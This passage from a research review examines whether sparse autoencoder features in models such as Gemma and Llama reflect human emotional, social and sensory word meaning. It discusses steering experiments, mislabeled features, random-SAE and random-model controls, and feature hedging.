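A model can convey joy by writing the word *joy* or by describing a scene that feels joyful. Presa and de Oliveira looked for features behind both in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For Llama, they used SAEs trained on the base model.

They searched for what they call naming-gates, features whose direction promotes the words for an emotion. One Llama feature promotes *embarrassment*, *shame* and *humiliation*, and adding its direction led a majority of five language-model judges to choose embarrassment for four of five texts. Other features work less directly. The one for awe promotes *atmospheric* and *feeling*, and the one for horror mainly promotes word endings such as *-lessly*, so a list of promoted words would not have identified either. The judges still recognised the intended emotion in every text.

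For joy in Llama, a search for a single feature failed at first. The researchers then added two directions together, one from an excitement feature and one from a feature for reverent, grateful first-person writing:

$$x' = x + 8.0\,\frac{d_{\text{excitement}}}{\lVert d_{\text{excitement}} \rVert} + 4.5\,\frac{d_{\text{reverent}}}{\lVert d_{\text{reverent}} \rVert}$$

Changing two features together produced writing that received all 15 votes for joy. Changing either feature alone produced excitement or reverence instead. Adoration needed three features: the romance feature, the reverent one, and one that favours physical detail over naming feelings. With all three changed, adoration received 12 of 15 votes.

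These scores come from very little text, since fifteen votes come from five judges reading the same three texts. The joy recipe was also the best of five the researchers tried. When they asked the judges a different question, some single features also produced joy in Llama. In Gemma, a single feature received 10 of 12 votes for joy, while the combined recipes mostly produced degraded text. The need to combine features may therefore depend more on how one SAE divides up the residual stream than on joy itself.

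Presa and de Oliveira tested random features, and adding the direction of one of them made the text incoherent. The judges had to choose an emotion, so they classed six of seven such texts as "confusion". A Llama feature produced aesthetic appreciation at a strength of 8 and confusion at 14. The researchers take this as a sign that the two emotions lie close together in the model, but the text may just have become incoherent at 14.

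A similar problem could affect the property lists from Gemma 3 4B. The language model that sorts the properties must put each one in a category, and no category is for nonsense. It would most likely count an irrelevant word as an association, so mild incoherence alone could produce a small rise like the 1.7 points for magnitude.

### Whether a good label makes a good lever

Researchers who want to steer a model usually look for a feature with a fitting description. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the assumption behind this on 90 SAEs for three models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well its feature descriptions predicted activations, much as McDougall and colleagues did. For steering, a judge rated how well the output expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$), each from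 0 to 2, and the score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{Steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Text that expresses the concept perfectly but is unreadable therefore scores zero.

Across all pairs of SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

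Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score in Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that ends at 2. The improvement was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (−0.07). They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features, but their data don't establish this. The correlation concerns how much an SAE gained from the selection, not how well it steered afterwards, and it compares whole SAEs rather than individual features.

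A feature with a clear meaning can still fail to steer the model well. Arad and colleagues describe one that is strongly active on *primary*, but amplifying it hardly affects the output until the model starts repeating *school*, apparently completing the phrase "primary school". Amplifying a feature that promotes *hair*, by contrast, produces coherent text. Choosing features by correlation has the same weakness as choosing them by label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly linked statistically to a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. The features with the highest correlations in Gemma 3 4B may therefore steer poorly even if the model has better ones for the same dimension.

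*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines individual features in Llama 3.1 8B. Some behave as their labels suggest. One for coffee is active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changes the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the letters *coff*. When it is set to a strong negative value, the model finishes a sentence about a funeral with *casket* instead of *coffin*. This feature does change what the model writes, but its label is wrong, and a steering test that used only prompts about drinks might well have seemed to confirm the label.

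Similar labels were no more reliable. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten test terms to fit each label. Only two of the five sets activated the intended feature more than the other four features. Three features in different layers, including the *coff* feature, have exactly the same label, but they respond to different words and steer the model differently.

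Steering strength caused further trouble. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model chose baseball. A tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed this to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. Ronge and colleagues call their method clamping, but they describe multiplying the activation, so that the new value is

$$f_i' = (1 + k)\,f_i$$

with $k$ as the coefficient. A coefficient of 1 therefore only doubles whatever activity the prompt produces, which may be little for a prompt that doesn't mention tennis. A coefficient of −1 would switch a feature off, and the −20 they used for the *coff* feature pushes hard in the opposite direction. The funeral result shows what that reversed push does, not what the model would write without the feature.

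Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they could not test a representative sample, so their work does not show how common such failures are. The examples do show that a label, a correlation and a steering effect can each be present without the others, so a feature called "social" needs separate evidence for all three.

### Influence and normal use

When clamping a feature causes Gemma 3 4B to write more social properties, the layers after that feature must be able to turn its direction into social words. But the clamp holds the feature at about twice its typical level for the noun that activates it most, and the model may rarely or never reach that level when it lists properties without steering. The unsteered model could be writing *friends* for *sympathy* without using this feature, perhaps because the two words often occur together.

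Ablation at normal strength comes closer to showing what the model uses, but it can fail in two ways. Removing a feature may change nothing because other features carry the same information, as the lower figures for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models suggest for emotions. Removal may also change a great deal because it damages the text in general, so ablation needs matched controls as much as clamping does.

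Even a clean ablation would not settle whether the model uses the feature as people use social meaning. People's lists differ from noun to noun in a stable way, so the feature's effect would have to differ in the same way. Chlapanis and colleagues could test this by ablating their social feature during ordinary property generation. If Gemma uses it as people use social meaning, social properties should disappear mainly from nouns for which people list many of them, and the mean r should fall further than after ablation of a matched feature. If social properties fell by a similar amount for every noun, that would show that Gemma uses the feature to write social words, but not to decide which concepts to use them for.

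## Control tests: random autoencoders, random models and human category judgements

A feature can correlate with people's social ratings of words, and make a model write more social words when amplified, without being a unit that the model learned and SAE training uncovered. Meaning may organise the residual stream so strongly that any large set of directions, even random ones, would include some that correlate with the ratings. Researchers test for this by randomising part of the SAE. The correlation could also come from the words' spelling or length, in which case it would appear even in a model that had learned nothing, so researchers also randomise the language model.

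### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions that keep some of their random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature's direction stays random, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
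- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that score the input stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared the versions on four measures: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Interpretability is again how well a feature's description predicts which passages activate it. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the one feature whose average activation differs most between two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from *Tokyo* to *Paris*. The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak.

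These are the results for one SAE type at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability and the ordinary SAE 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions "match" ordinary SAEs, citing this result and the scores for probing (0.69 frozen, 0.72 ordinary) and editing (0.73 frozen, 0.72 ordinary). But each frozen score comes from whichever version did best on that measure, and no single version does that well on all three. Across two models and three layers, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version,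 the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality. The gaps are still small enough to support the paper's narrower conclusion that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found a model's own features.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. If $d_0$ is the random start and $v$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1, the rule permits

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,v$$

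so a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with whatever direction training favours. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal, and its scores don't show what random directions can do.

The frozen encoder is the relevant control for word ratings, because correlating a feature with ratings uses only its activations, which come from the encoder. The other two versions let the encoder learn. With a frozen encoder, probing accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Training the encoder evidently helps, but random scoring directions are still useful for probing.

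### Why a random direction can follow a rating

Suppose the model's vectors for a set of nouns vary equally in $m$ perpendicular directions, and the social ratings follow exactly one of them. The scores along a random direction then correlate with the ratings by the cosine similarity between that direction and the social one. An SAE with 16,384 random directions has many chances to come close:

| Number of directions in which the nouns vary, $m$ | Typical best correlation among 16,384 random directions |
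|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.08 |
| 50 | about 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.9 |

Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effective $m$ is smaller than the length of the vector. Its value for the 751 nouns would have to be measured. Thresholds would lower the correlations somewhat, because they set a feature to zero for many words. Still, if the nouns differ mainly in a few dozen directions, random features could come close to the correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 that Chlapanis and colleagues found. Random directions pick up information that is in the model, so these correlations would differ from the chance correlations of features unrelated to a scale.

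### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as these features, and made each data vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

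When some true features occurred far more often than others, as is likely in real text, the SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. Feature frequency explains much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations in this data, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

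The three weaker types include JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and Gemma Scope 2 combines the two methods. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because their data leaves out correlations between features. But their data is harder than a real model's in one respect. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 typically disturb a feature's score by $\sqrt{19/100}$, or 0.44, compared with a signal of about 1. In 2,304 dimensions, the disturbance would be only 0.09. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to Gemma, but its SAEs probably also favour common features. That would favour a broad feature for food or emotion over one for a rare kind of experience.

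### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary TopK SAEs on it. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did this but kept the trained embeddings. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training began.

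A language model then described 100 features per SAE and used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a passage activated the feature. Scores for these judgements were similar for trained and random versions of the largest model, but the random versions of the smallest model did clearly worse than the trained one.

A random model can produce features that are easy to describe because it still represents a given token with the same vector each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for the token *lemon*, and "the word lemon" describes it perfectly. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency matters with another control, in which every occurrence of every token got a new random vector and scores fell almost to chance.

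To show what the scores miss, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. Without Shu and colleagues' normalisation, entropy is 0 for a feature active on a single token and $\log 8$, about 2.1, for one equally active on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later features respond to something more general than single words, but stayed low in the random models. They treat entropy as only a rough sign of abstractness, since a feature that responds to unrelated tokens would also score high. They claim that average interpretability scores fail to reveal anything extra that SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

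Comparing features with human ratings should separate trained from random models much better. A fully random model has no information that *lemon* and *bread* are both foods. A feature active for just one of 751 nouns can't correlate strongly with a taste scale, however easy the feature is to describe. But a random model could still have features for pieces of words that many nouns share. Endings such as *-ity* and *-ness* are common in abstract nouns, so a feature for one of them could correlate with concreteness, and through it with several of Troche's scales.

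### Running both controls on the 751 nouns

The random-encoder control needs no new SAE, because the noun test doesn't use the decoder. For each Gemma Scope 2 feature, researchers could draw a random direction and set a threshold that makes it active on chat text as often as the trained feature. They would then put these random features through the same candidate search and three prompts, choose the best one for each dimension using half the nouns, and correlate it with the ratings on the other half. Repeating this about twenty times would show how much the result depends on the random draw. Sparsity limits the highest possible correlation, so a fair comparison would also use random and trained features that are active for similar numbers of nouns.

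A fuller version would follow Korznikov and colleagues' recommendation to train the ordinary SAE and all three frozen ones on the same data with the same settings, preferably from several random starts. The ordinary SAE has to be trained too, since a difference between the frozen SAEs and the released Gemma Scope 2 SAEs could come from their training data. This would take a moderate amount of computation, as each SAE for Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The frozen decoder would be useful for steering, where the directions matter. If amplifying a random direction raised the share of social properties by as much as the chosen social feature did, we could conclude little about that feature from the steering result.

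For the random-model control, researchers would make two copies of Gemma 3 4B with randomised weights, keeping the trained embeddings in only one, and train an SAE on each copy. The training text would have to come from the original model because the random copies can't write usable replies. They also can't predict a missing noun, so the candidate search makes little sense for them. It would be better to test every feature in all versions.

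The position at which activations are read also matters, because a random model may carry very little information about a noun to the end of a prompt some forty words later. Its features could then fail at that position even if they respond to the noun itself. Reading activations at the noun's last token as well would avoid unfairly favoring the trained model.

The possible results would mean different things:

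| Version that matches the ordinary SAE on held-out nouns | What follows |
|---|---|
| Random encoder on the trained model | Gemma's vectors contain information about the ratings, but the correlation is no evidence that training the SAE isolated it in a feature |
| SAE on a random model with trained embeddings | The embeddings are enough to produce the correlation, so it is no evidence of anything the later layers learned |
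| SAE on a fully random model | The correlation probably comes from spelling, word length or other properties of the tokens |
| None of them | Training both the model and the SAE contributed, though the feature may still follow a related scale better |

A match in the second row is quite possible for some scales. Kozlowski and colleagues found that directions in Gemma 3's embeddings already correlate with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Embeddings are learned in training, so such a match would still reflect information about word meaning that the model has learned.

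The controls mainly test the claim that single SAE features are the right units for describing information about sensory or social meaning in Gemma's activity. Only a match by the fully random model would bear much on the broader claim that Gemma's activity contains such information.

### Human categories and sets of features

People also sort words into categories, and they consider some members more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a word's whole set of active features reflects such judgements. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and noted which features were active on its tokens. The similarity of two words is the Jaccard index, the number of features the words share divided by the number active for either:

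$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two words each activate 40 features and share 20, the index is 20/60, or 0.33. For comparison, they computed the cosine similarity between the words' residual-stream vectors. They then grouped the words by similarity and scored the groups against the human categories, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The scores below are for the best layer, except in the embedding column:

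| Model | Embeddings, before the first layer | Dense vectors | SAE feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The Gemma ranges cover six SAEs per model. In both model sizes, one SAE does slightly better than the dense vectors and five do worse. So splitting the vector into features doesn't make human categories easier to find, at least by this measure. The low scores for embeddings suggest that much of the category structure arises in the layers, which is some evidence that word vectors alone don't explain the match with people.

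The match with human typicality judgements was much worse. Within each category, Bolik and colleagues ranked the members by their similarity to the category's name, such as *bird*, and compared this ranking with the human one. For most categories, the rank correlations were close to zero. The feature sets matched the model's own dense similarities much better than they matched people's judgements.

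A single feature could still correlate with a graded scale despite these results, because set overlap ignores how strongly a feature is active. If four words have social ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a feature's activations match those ratings, the correlation is perfect, but set overlap only counts the feature as active for all four. The Jaccard index also gives a feature for grammar the same weight as one for food, so a single good feature would hardly affect it. Ignoring activation strength can't fully explain the poor typicality results, though, because cosine similarity between dense vectors does use strengths and follows typicality no better. Judging how typical a robin is may also require a different comparison from judging how strongly the word *robin* relates to colour.

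### Adding an adjective

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If features were simply a list of a thing's properties, adding *yellow* should add features and leave those for *shovel* in place. Bolik and colleagues tested this on 200 nouns by placing up to five adjectives before each. They recorded the features active on the noun and calculated the share that disappeared:

$$R = \frac{|F(\text{noun}) \setminus F(\text{adjectives + noun})|}{|F(\text{noun})|}$$

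If *shovel* activates 40 features on its own and 24 of them remain in *yellow shovel*, then $R$ is 16/40, or 0.4. The observed losses were typically between 20 and 60 per cent. They increased with the number of adjectives and tended to be larger in deeper layers.

For most of the Gemma SAEs, many of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, and their scores on the noun were usually just below the threshold rather than strongly negative, so a small change in the vector had been enough to switch them off. The researchers also added random combinations of feature directions to the vectors to test whether interference alone could cause such losses. The added directions caused losses of a similar size in some layers but didn't reproduce the increase in losses with depth.

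Bolik and colleagues don't compare the effect of adding adjectives with that of changes that keep the meaning the same, such as replacing "This is a shovel" with "Here is a shovel". Some features on the noun may respond to grammar. For example, a feature that responds to a noun directly after an article should switch off when an adjective comes between them. This fits the finding that the first adjective usually causes the largest loss. The figure of 20 to 60 per cent therefore overstates how much of the noun's meaning disappears, though it is unclear by how much.

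In the 751-noun test, a feature's correlation with people's ratings could depend on the words around the noun. People rated *funeral* by itself. A social feature that follows their ratings in three fixed prompts might not do so for *long funeral* or *expensive funeral*. Repeating the test with a few adjectives that should not change the ratings would check this.

### Abstract and social words in a very small model

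An independent researcher's experiments on Gemma 3 270M give a small but direct example of sensitivity to wording. They used the base version of the model and an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 15. Each pole had only ten words or phrases, such as *censorship* and *immigration policy* at one pole and *limestone* and *volcano* at the other.

In the first experiment, the features active for abstract and concrete prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.102. For social and nonsocial prompts it was 0.083. The overlap was higher, at 0.28 to 0.29, for positive and negative prompts and for animate and inanimate ones. But the two sides of each contrast used different sentence patterns. The abstract phrases appeared in a sentence about a debate, and the concrete words in one about what something is made of, so the patterns alone could have caused the low overlap between their features.

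The researcher then varied the wording for the abstract and concrete words:

| Text given to the model | Overlap between abstract and concrete features |
|---|---|
| Original patterns, different for each pole | 0.059 |
| Four neutral patterns, the same for both poles | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The word or phrase alone | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences, read at the word itself | 0.325 |

The original wording exaggerated the separation. Some separation remains with neutral wording, but there is no baseline from splitting the same words at random, so it's hard to say how low an overlap of 0.2 is. The Wikipedia figure isn't strictly comparable either, because varied sentences activate more features on both sides.

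The features that distinguished the poles also depended on the wording. How strongly a feature favored abstract or concrete words presented alone correlated at only 0.21 with how strongly it did so in full prompts. Fifty-seven features responded more strongly to the concrete words in at least four of the five patterns, and 18 responded more strongly to the abstract ones. Even some of these consistent features reflected coincidences in the word list. One responded to the letter *m*, which several of the concrete words contain. Removing such coincidences requires more words rather than different sentences, so a test with 751 nouns is much safer than one with twenty.

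The follow-up didn't include the social and nonsocial words, so their value of 0.083 comes only from the original patterns. It is poor evidence that social meaning has its own set of features.

### Two meanings in one feature

An SAE can also mix concepts that the model itself keeps apart. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE has too few features and the concepts tend to occur together, because the reconstruction error is then lower if one feature represents part of both.

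Their simplest example has two perpendicular directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE with a single feature. Think of $f_1$ as social meaning and $f_2$ as kinship, which occurs only together with social meaning. In 20 per cent of cases $f_1$ is active alone, in 5 per cent both are active, and otherwise neither is. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and there is no constant or sparsity penalty. The error is smallest when

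$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P(\text{both})}{P(f_1\text{ alone})} = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5$$

This gives an angle of about 13 degrees and the direction $0.97 f_1 + 0.23 f_2$. The average squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a feature that represents $f_1$ alone. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data also learned about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because adding some $f_2$ never makes the feature active more often. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the second.

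To look for the same effect in language models, they added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old features moved along the new directions. If the old features had contained parts of the new features' concepts, the old features should lose those parts. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still measurable at 65,536. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a new feature represented style sheets in web code, and the old feature that changed most along its direction represented the link attribute that web pages use to load style sheets.

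Extra width causes a different problem, called absorption, in which a general feature stops responding wherever a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature for American cities might be inactive for New York. Similarly, a social feature might be zero for *mother* because a kinship feature is active, which would lower the social feature's correlation with social ratings. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first features act as a narrow SAE, and Chanin and colleagues found that these features mix concepts more.

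This matters for the five Gemma 3 4B features that can be inspected, because their low index numbers probably place them in the part of the autoencoder most prone to mixing. Mixing could explain why the feature chosen for time seems to be about advantages and setbacks, but nobody has tested that feature for mixing.

Such a mixture would be hard to detect from a high correlation with ratings. Suppose a feature combines standardised social and emotional ratings in the proportions above, 0.97 to 0.23, and the two scales correlate at 0.67, as Troche's factor loadings suggest. The feature would correlate with the social scale at 0.99. Its correlation with the emotional scale would be 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a purely social feature. Controlling for the social ratings would expose the mixture, because the feature's remaining variation would follow the emotional ratings.
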